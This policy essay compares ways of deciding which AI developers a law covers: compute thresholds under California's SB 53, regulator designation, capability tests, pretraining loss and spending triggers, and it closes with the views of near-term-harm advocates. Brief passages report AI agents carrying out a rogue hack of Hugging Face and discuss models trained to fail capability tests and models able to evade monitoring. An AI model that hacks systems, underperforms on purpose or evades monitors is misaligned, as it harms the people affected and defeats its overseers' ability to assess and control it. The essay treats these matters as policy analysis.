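Inference compute, the computation a trained model uses while answering, raises a harder problem. A model often does better on difficult tasks if it can reason for longer or make many attempts. According to Pistillo and Villalobos, using 100 to 1,000 times more inference compute than usual typically allows a developer to use about 100 times less for training. That trade makes little sense for a chatbot with millions of users, but it might be worthwhile for someone who wants a single working exploit. Pistillo and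 Villalobos suggest that regulators take inference into account when they calculate whether a model crosses the threshold. It is hard to see how regulators could do this, since customers determine much of the inference compute after release.

Reinforcement learning is further training in which a model attempts tasks and receives a reward for success. A law can count the compute this uses, but it may add much more capability than its share of the training compute would suggest. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements made after the main training run can raise a model's capability as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would.

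A product may also consist of many models working together. If a developer trains ten specialised models with 3 × 10^25 operations each, none of them reaches California's threshold of 10^26, although the whole system used three times that amount. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) similarly points out that the systemic-risk rules in the EU's AI Act were written for "models", when "systems" and "agents" may become the more important sources of risk.

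Caputo mainly argued that pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, might be reaching its limits as good data ran out, and that developers were turning to reasoning at inference time instead. The prediction about pretraining looks wrong so far. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that OpenAI's models have improved at predicting a private sample of the company's own code about seven times faster since early 2026 than they did from 2022 through 2025. Caputo's legal concern still applies, because a law that relies on the size of the training run will miss capability gains that come from elsewhere, including from more efficient pretraining.

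### Claude models below California's line

In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with under 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. Kaplan attributes recent gains mainly to better algorithms and says public estimates of Claude's training compute have typically been too high.

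*backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, cites a clarification by Anthropic's Sam McCandlish that the figure includes reinforcement learning and other post-training. This counts against one possible explanation, that the figure left out later stages of training.

SB 53 may still cover Anthropic. The law defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model above the 10^26 threshold, so one such model is enough, even if it is never released. Kaplan wrote "most", which leaves room for exceptions, and Vladimir Nesov guessed that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, used more than 10^26. If so, Anthropic is a frontier developer, and its revenue is far above the $500 million at which the heavier duties begin.

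SB 53 requires a developer to publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model. A Claude model trained below the statute's compute threshold is not a frontier model, so Anthropic could apparently release it without that report, even if it was the most capable model on the market for some purposes. A company that trained only models below the threshold would not be a frontier developer, and SB 53 would require nothing of it.

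Whether a model crosses the threshold also depends on which computation its developer must count. The definition on the California Department of Technology's website includes computation for the original training run and for any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that the developer applies to an earlier model. If a developer spends 7 × 10^25 operations on a base model and another 4 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning, the total is 1.1 × 10^26 and the law applies.

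Heim and Koessler argued in 2024 for counting only pretraining compute, because fine-tuning usually adds only about 1% to the total and measuring again after every small change is impractical. California's rule, which also counts later training, seems better because it catches the cases where that training is large and makes almost no difference otherwise. Under the statute, a company is a frontier developer only if it has itself used, or intends to use, enough compute to cross the threshold, so a small firm that lightly fine-tunes another company's huge model does not become one.

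The rule will not bring many of the Claude models back under the law, because Kaplan's figures already include reinforcement learning. But if Anthropic built one release by continuing to train an earlier one, California's definition appears to count the compute used to train both, and it is unclear whether Kaplan's figures do.

Distillation, which trains a new model on a larger model's outputs, is a clearer gap. It does not modify the larger model, so the wording does not seem to count the larger model's compute. A recital to the EU's AI Act, which guides how courts read the Act, goes somewhat further by including the computation used to generate synthetic training data.

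Kaplan's disclosure also weakens the claim that outsiders can verify compute. Nesov had guessed that Anthropic trained its Opus 4 models with about 3 × 10^26 operations, but cut the estimate to roughly a quarter of that after the disclosure. A cloud provider can still count the chips it rents out and the hours they run. But the public can't reliably work out the total from a finished model, and neither can a regulator without the provider's or the developer's records.

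Compute is still important. Kaplan calls it "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A company may need an enormous amount for experiments even if each final training run is modest.

### Alternatives to a high compute threshold

Legislators could lower the line, let a regulator designate models, test what models can do, or measure how well they predict text.

| Trigger | Who can measure it | When | How a developer could game it |
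| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lower compute line | The developer; a cloud provider can check | Before training | Distil a larger model, divide the work among several models, or rely on inference |
| Designation | The regulator, using developers' information | Once the regulator knows about the model | Withhold information or lobby |
| Tested capabilities | The developer or an independent tester | Mostly after training | Test the model badly or train it to fail |
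| Pretraining loss | The developer; outsiders need access to the raw model | During and after pretraining | Choose convenient test text, or shift effort to reinforcement learning |

### A lower line and Anthropic's draft bill

Lowering the threshold from California's 10^26 to 10^25 would cover any Claude models that used an amount of compute between the two. Kaplan has said that many used "considerably less" than 10^26, but not how many fell in that range. The improvement would not last. If compute needs fall sixfold a year, that decline would offset a tenfold cut in the threshold in about 15 months.

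A lower threshold also covers many more developers. Pistillo and Villalobos counted around 20 models above 10^25 FLOP at the end of 2024. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts between 103 and 306 by the end of 2028. Such forecasts depend on how much compute outsiders believe developers are using, so Kaplan's remark about overestimates is a reason for some caution. But there is little doubt that the number will rise, and Epoch AI concludes that any law with a compute threshold must either cope with a large number of models or raise the threshold over time. Covering many models is easier if the duties are light. A notification and a standard set of tests might be reasonable for 300 models, while an annual audit of each one would be expensive for small developers and would stretch the supply of good auditors.

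Anthropic chose a threshold of 10^25 for a draft federal bill that it circulated to lawmakers and Politico published in October 2026. The draft would require outside evaluators to assess developers' models and practices for catastrophic risk. But Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, points out that the draft sets no standards for these evaluators, who could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of the legal think tank LawAI expects them to compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. The FRONTIER Act, a rival bill that two members of Congress introduced in July, does set standards or licensing requirements for evaluators.

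The draft would also make a dangerous model hard to block. The Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court and make its own detailed case that the model posed a risk, separate from any evaluator's findings. The court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider the harm a blocking order would do to the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode notes that the draft does not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

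The June export order gave Anthropic some reason to want a judge involved, and a court that demands evidence is a sensible protection against such orders. But a balancing test that lists only the harms of blocking a model is one-sided, and a full court case may take too long when the model is already in use. The draft would also override state laws on frontier AI and bar state courts and legislatures from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin thinks the draft would probably make frontier models harder to restrict than they are under existing law. After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs said that the language on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. The draft's lower threshold gave it a wider reach, but it would have produced a weaker law than that reach suggests.

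### Designation by a regulator

The EU's AI Act uses a compute threshold, but Article 51 also lets the European Commission place a model in the systemic-risk category if it decides the model has "high-impact capabilities". The Commission can also update the threshold as technology changes. If an efficient model turned out to be unusually good at hacking, the Commission could add it to the category whatever its training compute. Kaplan's disclosure is therefore a smaller problem for the EU's law than for California's, which has no such route.

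Designation works only if the regulator knows which models to examine. Caputo argues that the EU's system implicitly depends on there being a small group of leading companies that officials can follow. Caputo also argues that the 10^25 line will matter more in practice than the word "presumption" implies, because it gives officials a definite cutoff. If dozens of companies could train a frontier model cheaply, the Commission might learn about one only after its release. A developer that expected designation would have little reason to volunteer test results that would justify it.

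Discretion can also be arbitrary, and a developer can't predict an official's decision the way it can calculate its compute in advance. Published criteria and a right of appeal would help, as would a rule that designation brings duties to test and report before any restriction.

California's legislature was less willing to delegate. A California State Assembly analysis records an amendment to SB 53 that removed the attorney general's power to adjust the bill's definitions. Instead, the Department of Technology must review them by January 1, 2027, and every year after, but it can only recommend changes to the legislature. The department must consider, among other things, whether developers can determine their status before training, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify it. Those criteria favour keeping some kind of compute threshold, even though the review is also meant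 to keep the definition at the actual frontier.

The first review comes while California is reconsidering the law more broadly. According to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), SB 53 did not cover the hack of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. OpenAI had opposed the law but asked the state to strengthen it after the hack (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). In November the governor's office announced next steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight.

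### Tested capabilities

A capability trigger would apply the law to any model that could do certain things, such as find and exploit software flaws without help. This is closest to what legislators worry about, and it would cover these models regardless of how efficiently they were trained.

An early draft of California's SB 1047, which was later vetoed, used a hybrid of compute and capability. It covered any model whose developer could reasonably expect it to perform as well on general benchmarks as a model trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. The standard would have stayed at that level of capability even as algorithmic progress reduced the compute needed to reach it. The final bill replaced it with thresholds of 10^26 operations and a training cost above $100 million. A plausible reason to prefer this simpler rule is certainty for developers, who can't be sure how a model will score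 until they have trained it.

Capability tests also become less useful as models improve. Ho and colleagues note that most benchmarks saturate within years or even months, because the best models get nearly everything right and their scores no longer distinguish them. They therefore combined many benchmarks into one scale, which lets researchers compare models that never took the same test. A legal threshold based on such a scale could stay usable for longer, but the scale measures general ability, so a dangerous specialised biology model might score poorly. METR, a research group that evaluates leading models, also reports in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) that the capabilities most relevant to automating AI research are becoming harder to measure.

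Developers normally want high test scores, which they can advertise. If a high score brought new legal duties, a developer would benefit from giving the model poor instructions or too little computation, and could even train it to fail particular questions. Independent testers with full access to the model could catch some of this. They would need a budget for inference, because a model that fails a task with the usual amount of computation may succeed with a hundred times more.

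Heim and Koessler propose using compute first, to decide which developers must run the tests, and then capability, to decide which precautions follow. SB 53 uses its compute threshold differently. It has no lower tier of models that developers must test to find out whether they belong in a higher one.

### Pretraining loss

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a measure that sits between compute and capability. Pretraining loss is the average error a model makes when it predicts text it has not seen, before reinforcement learning or other later training. For a text of T tokens,

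loss = −(1/T) × Σ log p(token)

where p(token) is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, and the sum runs over the whole text. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of log 2, or about 0.69. Perplexity expresses the same quantity differently, as e raised to the power of the loss, which in this case is 2. Lower values mean better prediction.

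Loss has an advantage over compute because it falls when a developer finds a better algorithm. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes Pachocki's hope that companies will use loss to compare models and inform shared safety standards. Under the proposal, each company would commit not to go below a certain loss until it could understand and monitor its models' behaviour well enough. Developers can forecast loss from scaling laws and measure it during training, so they could know in advance that they were approaching the limit.

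Cotra and Denain fitted a trend to results that Pachocki published for 13 OpenAI models. They found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that METR's measures of capability showed no equivalent acceleration. OpenAI measured the loss on its own code, so the faster fall could partly reflect an emphasis on programming.

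Kaplan's data show a more basic problem, which is that pretraining loss can be a poor guide to capability. Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 had nearly the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capability index. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better loss than its reasoning model o3, yet scored 137 to o3's 149. Small gaps in the index may mean little because the test set-ups differed. Still, a limit on loss alone would have restricted GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. Kaplan warns that such a limit could also push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which may bring its own alignment risks.

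Loss would also be difficult to verify. OpenAI and Anthropic measure it on different private texts, so their numbers aren't directly comparable. A law would need a common text, and developers would have to keep it out of their training data, because a model that has already seen the text will predict it too well. Including the text by mistake would at least make a model look more capable than it is. A developer trying to stay outside the law would make its model look less capable by leaving anything similar to the text out of its training data. An inspector would also need access to the raw model, which companies rarely release.

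Kaplan proposes judging models by a combination of their final capabilities, their ability to evade monitoring, and how much of the work of building new AI systems they do themselves. Independent evaluators would have access to what happens inside the laboratories. This is a more convincing basis than loss alone for agreements among a few companies that already share data, but it would be an awkward test for whether a law applies, because a new company could not tell before training its first large model whether it was covered.

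## Regulating developers by size and spending

A company can't be sure how capable its next model will be, but it knows roughly what it will spend on research this year. The sample statute that Ball and Ramakrishnan published in July 2025 would apply frontier rules to anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or who plans to spend that much in the current one. Only work on broadly capable models counts, so a company could spend billions on software for self-driving cars without being covered. The wording and the figure are illustrative, and legislators could choose another amount, count only spending on computing power, or add a test based on the company's models.

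Entity-based regulation applies to developers based on a property of the developer, such as its size or spending. The duties it imposes can be lenient or strict. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a range from regular disclosures, through a mandatory chief risk officer who reports to the board, to the constant inspection that nuclear power plants face. They don't choose among these and admit that they might disagree with each other. Ball later joined the White House science office and, according to Ziosi, now works at OpenAI, which the proposal would cover.

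### Risks that no single model creates

Ball and Ramakrishnan describe several dangers besides algorithm theft that a law about individual models could overlook. An employee might sabotage the systems that keep a company's models safe, or the company might quietly abolish an internal check meant to prevent such sabotage.

Models can also be more dangerous together than apart. Suppose a developer has a very capable agent that was not trained on non-public data about making biological weapons, and a much weaker model that was trained on some. Anyone with access to both might get the knowledge they need from the weaker model and the skill from the agent. Testing the two models separately could miss this risk.

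These examples are a good argument for duties that cover the whole company, but a weak one for a trigger based on spending. A law can select companies by the models they develop and then regulate everything those companies do, as California's SB 53 already does in part. The case for a spending trigger therefore depends on whether a law can identify companies more easily than models.

### Defining a company instead of a model

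Ball and Ramakrishnan think laws can target developers by size and spending, because the leading companies and their budgets change more slowly than the technology. Legislators with no technical training can follow those changes, whereas new training methods keep making compute thresholds less effective. Anthropic, for example, trained most of its 2026 models below California's compute threshold, but it surely spends far more than $1 billion a year on research, so a spending trigger would cover it however efficient its training became.

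A spending trigger also makes it less important to decide what counts as a new model. Developers constantly fine-tune, combine and adjust their models, so a law that requires a report on each new model has to specify which changes matter. SB 53 requires a report for a new or "substantially modified" frontier model. According to the text in AGORA, each large developer explains in its safety framework how it decides when a model has changed enough to require a report. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest covered companies could instead report at regular intervals on major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies in any of their models. Between reports, they would also disclose any major decision likely to raise capabilities or risks substantially.

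If a company's legal status depended on its budget, it would not gain by testing its models badly, as it might if that status depended on the models' capabilities.

The main precedent is finance. US regulators supervise banks and insurers largely as institutions, with different rules for different sizes, while the rules for medicines apply to each drug. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that a failure inside a bank can make a safe financial product dangerous overnight, but that a drug maker usually can't make a drug already on the market riskier. A developer that hosts its own model resembles the bank, since it can change the model or weaken its safeguards at any time. A developer that publishes its weights is more like the drug maker. It can't change the copies other people have downloaded, so the model's condition on the day of release matters most. The analogy therefore supports entity-based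 regulation more strongly for closed models than for open ones.

A spending threshold would still need updating, because growing investment will push more companies above $1 billion and cheaper training will let others reach the frontier for less. The threshold would also need accounting rules. Ball and Ramakrishnan rightly complain that compute thresholds raise awkward questions, such as whether to count failed training runs or the compute that generates synthetic data. A research budget includes both, but someone must still decide whether chips count in full in the year a company buys them, and how to divide the salary of an engineer who works on both research and products. Companies already answer such questions for their tax returns and published accounts, so they should be easier to settle than the technical questions about compute.

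### Hard cases for a spending trigger

The strongest objection to the proposal is that a small firm could train a dangerous model cheaply. Suppose a firm uses published methods and $20 million to train a model that can help an amateur make a pathogen. The firm would fall far below the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that rules for the largest developers would still be necessary, because the most advanced systems will bring distinctive risks that society needs to understand. This is a reason to make entity-based rules one part of the law, but those rules would still leave the small firm's model unregulated.

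They concede this, and write that they "do not have any very good answer" for dangerous systems behind the frontier. If only a manageable number of firms could build such systems, a second set of rules for companies might work. If many could, governments might have to restrict who may possess or use powerful models, which would threaten personal liberty and might fail without close international cooperation. They are more confident about making critical infrastructure harder to attack, partly by using frontier models for defence. The objection favours capability tests or designation by a regulator, either of which could reach a small firm once somebody noticed its model. It doesn't favour compute thresholds, because they also miss models that are cheap to train.

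The paper does not work out an answer to the problem of foreign developers of open-weight models. The sample text has no exemption for foreign companies, so a Chinese developer with a large enough budget would meet the definition. But an American regulator would struggle to check its accounts and could do little to a company with no staff or assets in the United States. A dollar threshold would also apply unevenly across countries, because the same research costs less where engineers earn less. A rule attached to the model could at least apply to American cloud companies that host it, whoever trained it, whereas a rule that applies only to large developers would cover those companies only if they were large developers themselves.

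Ball and Ramakrishnan have a better answer to the objection that a company could avoid regulation by splitting itself into subsidiaries that each spend less than $1 billion. Courts can sometimes hold owners responsible for a company they use as a shell, labour law can treat closely linked businesses as one employer, and banking regulators look for common control. Such a split would also be obvious because there are so few companies at the frontier.

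When SB 53 measures a developer's revenue, it includes the revenue of any company under the same control, but it has no matching rule for compute. Suppose one subsidiary trained a base model to just below the compute threshold and another applied enough reinforcement learning to take the total past it. Read literally, the law would treat neither as a frontier developer, because neither crossed the threshold by itself. A court might well treat the two as one developer. Research that a developer passes to an independent company would be harder to deal with, because the two companies are not under common control.

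A spending trigger would also cover a large company with harmless models, perhaps one that spends heavily and gets poor results. Ball and Ramakrishnan don't discuss this case directly. If the company only has to report dangerous capabilities and finds none, it can send a short report, and little harm is done. Stricter duties would do more harm. For example, a limit on research would hold back a company that poses little danger and could stop it from catching up with rivals that pose more.

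### What SB 53 requires of smaller developers

SB 53 uses training compute to determine which developers it covers, and it places heavier duties on those with more than $500 million in revenue. Covered developers below that line are small only in revenue, since each has at least begun to train a model large enough to be covered.

According to the text in AGORA, these smaller developers must publish a transparency report with each new frontier model. The report needs little more than contact details, the release date, the languages and types of output, and the intended uses and restrictions. They must also report critical safety incidents, and may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk or retaliate against safety staff who report serious dangers. They are exempt from the duties on safety frameworks and in-house use, and need not publish risk assessment summaries or give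 employees an anonymous way to raise concerns.

The statute's civil penalties apply only to large developers, so a smaller developer that hid an incident would break the law but not face a fine under it. The rule against retaliation can be enforced against smaller developers too, because employees can sue any frontier developer that breaks it.

Revenue is a reasonable measure of whether a company can afford to comply, and the legislature's findings include the aim of not burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. But revenue is a poor measure of danger. A startup that raised $3 billion from investors and trained one of the world's best models would have only the lighter duties if it sold nothing. A test based on research spending would cover it before it had any revenue. According to a California State Assembly analysis, legislators raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to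 $500 million, one of several changes to address opponents' concerns. A bill in the Massachusetts Legislature has the same two tiers.

California could still change the test. Ziosi lists which companies to cover among the choices the state faces in implementing the law. In its annual review, the Department of Technology must consider whether the upper tier fits "well-resourced" developers, a description that surely includes a company with a huge research budget and no sales.

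### Michigan's H.B. 4668 and California's SB 27

The Michigan Legislature's *House Bill No. 4668* (2025) sets its thresholds in dollars rather than FLOPs. It would cover a developer that has trained a general-purpose model using at least $5 million of computing power and, over the previous 12 months, has developed models using at least $100 million in total. A developer that made ten models at $12 million each in that period would qualify. The bill values computing power at US cloud prices, so a company could not fall below the thresholds by owning its chips or negotiating a discount.

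Every 90 days, the developer would have to publish a risk assessment. For each kind of risk, it would cover the developer's model, released or not, that would pose the highest risk without safeguards. This is close to the regular disclosure that Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest. Developers could leave low-risk models out of their safety protocols if they explained how they identified those models, which would help a large company whose models are harmless. But the bill counts only the computing power used for the models a company develops, so it omits salaries and perhaps experiments that never lead to a model. CSIS reported in mid-2026 that the bill was not close to final approval.

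California's SB 27 is much more ambitious. White reports in *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills* that state senator Josh Becker and Attorney General Rob Bonta presented it on December 7, 2026. It would apply to a developer that has spent more than $1 billion on frontier research over the previous 12 months, counting computing power and staff pay, and has trained at least one model using more than 10^25 operations.

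*Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) explains the bill's two main restrictions, which would begin on April 1, 2027. The first would cap the share of a company's computing power that it could use for frontier research, including training, experiments and running AI agents. The second would impose a waiting period each time a developer changed a model's weights. During that period the developer could train the model further, test it, sell access to it and use it for safety work, but could not use it to help build better AI. The bill does not yet specify the percentage or the length of the wait. A law that regulated only individual models could not impose the cap, because the cap limits how a company divides its computing power between research and other uses.

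The table applies the four tests to three imaginary developers. The two larger ones are assumed to do nearly all their research on models trained with more than 10^25 operations.

| Imaginary developer | $1 billion spending test alone | SB 53 | Michigan H.B. 4668 | SB 27 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Startup with no revenue and a $2 billion research budget, including $300 million of computing power for its models; largest model 2 × 10^26 | Covered | Lighter duties only | Covered | Covered |
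| Company with $5 billion in revenue and a $3 billion research budget, including $150 million of computing power for its models; largest model 8 × 10^25 | Covered | Not covered | Covered | Covered |
| Small firm with a $20 million budget and a dangerous model trained with 5 × 10^24 | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

SB 27's compute threshold brings back some of the problems that a spending trigger should avoid. Lifland and colleagues support the bill because they want to slow AI development, and they advised one of its co-sponsors, but they warn that only research on models above 10^25 operations counts towards the $1 billion spending trigger. A company might therefore avoid being covered by doing more of its research on smaller models. Even a covered company could use a new model below the threshold for research without waiting. Lifland and colleagues think such a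 model could probably outperform the larger, older models for which the wait of several months had ended.

That depends on how large the older models are. At the rate of progress Ho and colleagues estimated, a new model trained with just under 10^25 operations would match one trained with about 2.4 × 10^25 six months earlier. It would not match one trained with 10^26 unless progress had become much faster. The exemption would most help companies whose best models are already fairly small. Lifland and colleagues recommend removing or revising it.

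They also point out that startups could do AI research with a large developer's newest models, without a waiting period or using up any of the developer's cap. The results might then reach the developer. Enforcement would be weak at first, because each developer could choose how to measure its computing power, and independent checks of its reports would not begin until October 2028.

Company-based triggers have some appeal even for critics of AI regulation. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected that the 10^25 compute threshold in Anthropic's draft federal bill would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. But in the same post, which appears in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he said some of the draft's ideas could be reasonable "if limited to true frontier companies". SB 27 uses the same threshold,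 but its spending test would exempt nearly all startups.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, expects critics to say that SB 27 would protect the leading companies from competition, and replies that it would put OpenAI, Anthropic and Google at a disadvantage. The reply is right about the direct effects, since the limits would apply to the leaders and not to their smaller rivals. SB 27 would also give a company approaching $1 billion in research spending a strong reason to stay just below that amount.

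## What near-term-harm advocates want regulated

California's SB 53 and similar laws do nothing for a man whom police arrest because face recognition software picked the wrong person. They also do nothing for a contractor who reads violent text all day so that a chatbot will learn not to write it. Near-term-harm advocates put people like these first. The best known include the computer scientists Timnit Gebru and Deborah Raji, the linguist Emily Bender, and the AI Now Institute, a policy research group that dates from 2017. Their case comes down to four claims:

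1. AI already injures identifiable people.
2. The injuries follow from choices that particular companies make about what to build, whose data to take and where to use the product.
3. The injured people often can't opt out, and they have little power to get a mistake corrected or compensated.
4. The law should therefore deal with what companies are doing now.

This argument could support regulation at any stage, because a company's harmful choice might be to scrape photographs, release a model without testing it, or deploy a tool. Many of these advocates have therefore asked for much more than rules on applications.

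### The reply to the pause letter

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. The letter cited a 2021 paper on the risks of large language models, known as "Stochastic Parrots", by Gebru, Bender, Margaret Mitchell and Angelina McMillan-Major. One of its warnings, quoted in Rolling Stone India, was that white supremacist and misogynistic views are more common in the training data than in the general population.

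Three days after the letter citing their paper came out, Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) responded with *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*. They agreed with a few of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarks for synthetic media, but objected that it addressed none of the harms already under way. They named the exploitation of workers and "massive data theft", the spread of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few hands. They blamed companies for these harms: "Accountability properly lies not with the artifacts but with their builders."

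Near-term-harm advocates want rules for outputs, training data and models. Companies would have to make it clear when people are looking at synthetic media, document and disclose their training data and model architectures, and answer for what their products generate. The last demand is vague. If a lawyer files a brief containing cases that a chatbot invented, the statement offers no way to decide whether the developer, the lawyer or both are at fault. Disclosure also has limits, since a company could truthfully report that it took millions of drawings without permission and then carry on. Disclosure would mainly help artists who already have a legal claim and need evidence for it.

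In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Mitchell also said it was unclear what counted as "more powerful than GPT4", the letter's threshold. Legislators have struggled with that question since.

In early 2024, Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna gave a longer list of harms in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*. It includes wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, discrimination in housing and health care, and management software that cheats workers of their wages. They also wrote that language models do not understand text and cannot reason. That claim is harder to defend now that models find and exploit software flaws on their own, but the argument about present harm doesn't depend on it. A hiring tool can reason well and still discriminate, and employers will probably trust a capable tool with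 more decisions.

### AI Now's brief on general-purpose AI

A brief about the EU's AI Act is the best evidence that near-term-harm advocates want more than use-based rules. The European Commission's 2021 draft reserved many duties for high-risk uses, such as screening CVs. A general-purpose model has no particular use, so the draft effectively exempted its developer and put responsibility on whoever adapted the model for a high-risk purpose.

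In April 2023 Kak, Myers West and colleagues, including Gebru, tried to close this gap. They argued in *Five considerations to guide the regulation of “General Purpose AI”* (2023) that the Act should cover such models from data collection onwards. The Mozilla Foundation, where one co-author worked, counted 57 people and organisations that signed in support.

Much of these advocates' argument concerns which problems a model's customers can fix. General-purpose models can memorise phone numbers, addresses and medical documents and then repeat them. A clinic that builds an appointment assistant on such a model can filter its replies, but it can't inspect the training data or remove a person's records from the weights. Kak and colleagues conclude that these risks "cannot be effectively mitigated at the application layer". This is a little too strong, because a good filter does reduce the risk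 in one product. But every other product built on the model needs its own filter, and the smallest companies are the least able to make one.

They also worried about incentives, because if only the customer is responsible, a developer can profit from a recruiter's product without answering for its faults. The Council of the EU, which represents member governments, had proposed some duties for developers, but a developer could avoid them by ruling out high-risk uses in its instructions, unless it had sufficient reason to expect misuse. It might write "not for recruitment" deep in a manual, and a small firm that built a hiring tool anyway would take the blame for biases in data it had never seen. Kak and colleagues compare such disclaimers to privacy notices, which usually fail to tell people how companies use their data.

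Anderljung and Korinek's case for frontier regulation also relies on customers being unable to repair a model, but the brief by Kak and colleagues bases coverage on versatility, with no minimum amount of compute. They wanted the law to cover any model that someone could adapt to several high-risk uses, including statistical models that predict health risks or allocate welfare benefits. The Meta model with the widest racial gap in the hiring audit would surely qualify, though it is far too small for SB 53 to cover.

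A trigger this broad would cover a huge number of models, many of them from small developers. Open Future's *AI Now Institute policy brief on GPAI* (2023) points out that AI Now's brief does not treat open-source AI separately. A few volunteers who published a modest model would apparently have to do the same kind of diligence as Google.

The duties are mostly documentation and testing before release. Kak and colleagues warn against relying on a single accuracy score, which can hide a high error rate in a smaller group. Suppose a face recognition system correctly identifies 99% of the people in a majority group that makes up 90% of the test set, and 79% of everyone else. Its overall accuracy is 97%, even though it gets about one in five members of the minority wrong.

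Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres have since made a more radical argument about testing. As Globaia summarises it, engineers normally test a system against the task it is meant to do, so they cannot use that method on a system meant to do any task. If Gebru and Torres are right, documentation and audits will never be enough to show that such a system is safe. Their argument is close to the reasoning behind the Sanders-Casar ban.

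Some scholars of algorithmic discrimination draw the opposite conclusion from generative models' many uses. In *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* (2025), Wang, Barocas, Selbst and Venkatasubramanian argue that this variety makes the models poor targets for regulation, and that rules should target uses and impacts instead. One model can write children's stories, draft contracts and screen tenants, and each use raises different problems. These uses mainly share technical features, such as the model's size, so rules covering all of them end up "broad in scope, but shallow in substance".

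This is a strong objection to making a developer certify that its model is fair, since fairness in lending and fairness in hiring need different tests. It is a much weaker objection to requiring developers to document their data or keep medical records out of it, because they can do both without knowing how the model will be used. Wang and Barocas also want regulators to consider everything that contributes to the risk in a given use, so they would not exempt developers entirely.

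The final AI Act gives developers of general-purpose models duties of their own. Gebru's opponents had wanted something similar. In July 2023, the Future of Life Institute (2023) asked the EU to treat foundation models and generative systems as general-purpose AI under the Act.

### From data to corporate power

AI Now has since moved further from applications. In *Artificial Power*, a report for the institute, Brennan, Kak and Myers West (2025) describe a "misplaced focus" on whether one system or application is good or bad. They would rather ask whether society should accept the power of the companies behind it. They assume that AI firms will not restrain themselves, so their "zero trust" agenda includes strict limits on the most harmful uses, rules for the whole life cycle of an AI system, and a ban on companies "grading their own homework".

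They also support antitrust action, such as the US government's attempt to make Google sell its Chrome browser. They argue that a few firms control the data, cloud computing and routes to customers, so even a startup with a less intrusive product would depend on them. Unions are another check, because they can bargain over how employers use AI.

Breaking up companies would not reliably prevent particular injuries. Ten medium-sized firms could scrape as much data as one giant and sell equally biased tools, and competition might make them more careless. Antitrust would do more to address the third claim in the argument, because people have some power over a provider they can leave. It would not help a job applicant, who doesn't choose the employer's software.

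By June 2026 AI Now had added finance to the areas it wanted regulated. Myers West (2026) told the US Senate's banking committee in *Prepared Testimony and Statement for the Record* that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft expected to spend about $700 billion that year, and that the industry was increasingly borrowing to pay for data centres. Some of the borrowing goes through separate legal entities, which keeps it off the technology companies' balance sheets. New York's and Pennsylvania's state pension plans have invested in a fund that helped to finance Meta's data centres in Louisiana, so retirees carry part of the risk. She asked Congress to investigate federal support for AI firms and urged closer oversight of these financing deals.

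This resembles entity-based regulation, but it also covers lenders and cloud providers that train no models. These advocates are concerned with future harms, such as a crash that wipes out people's savings, as well as those that have already happened.

In *AI's Hippocratic Oath*, law professor Chinmayi Sharma (2025) proposes another target, the individual engineer. Engineers would need a licence to build commercial AI products, much as doctors need one to practise. An engineer who risked losing that licence could refuse an order to ship an unsafe product. However, the profession would write and enforce its own standards, which is hard to reconcile with AI Now's opposition to letting the industry evaluate itself.

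### Which rules would have prevented recent harms

Kak and colleagues describe how one harm can build up along the supply chain. A company scrapes people's photographs without consent, someone trains a face recognition tool on them, and the tool then misidentifies suspects from a racial minority. A rule against arresting anyone based on a match alone would protect the suspects best, because it works even when the software is wrong. But it would come too late for the people in the photographs, because only a limit on data collection could have protected them. Rules on use also come too late for workers traumatised by labelling data, who were hurt before there was a product.

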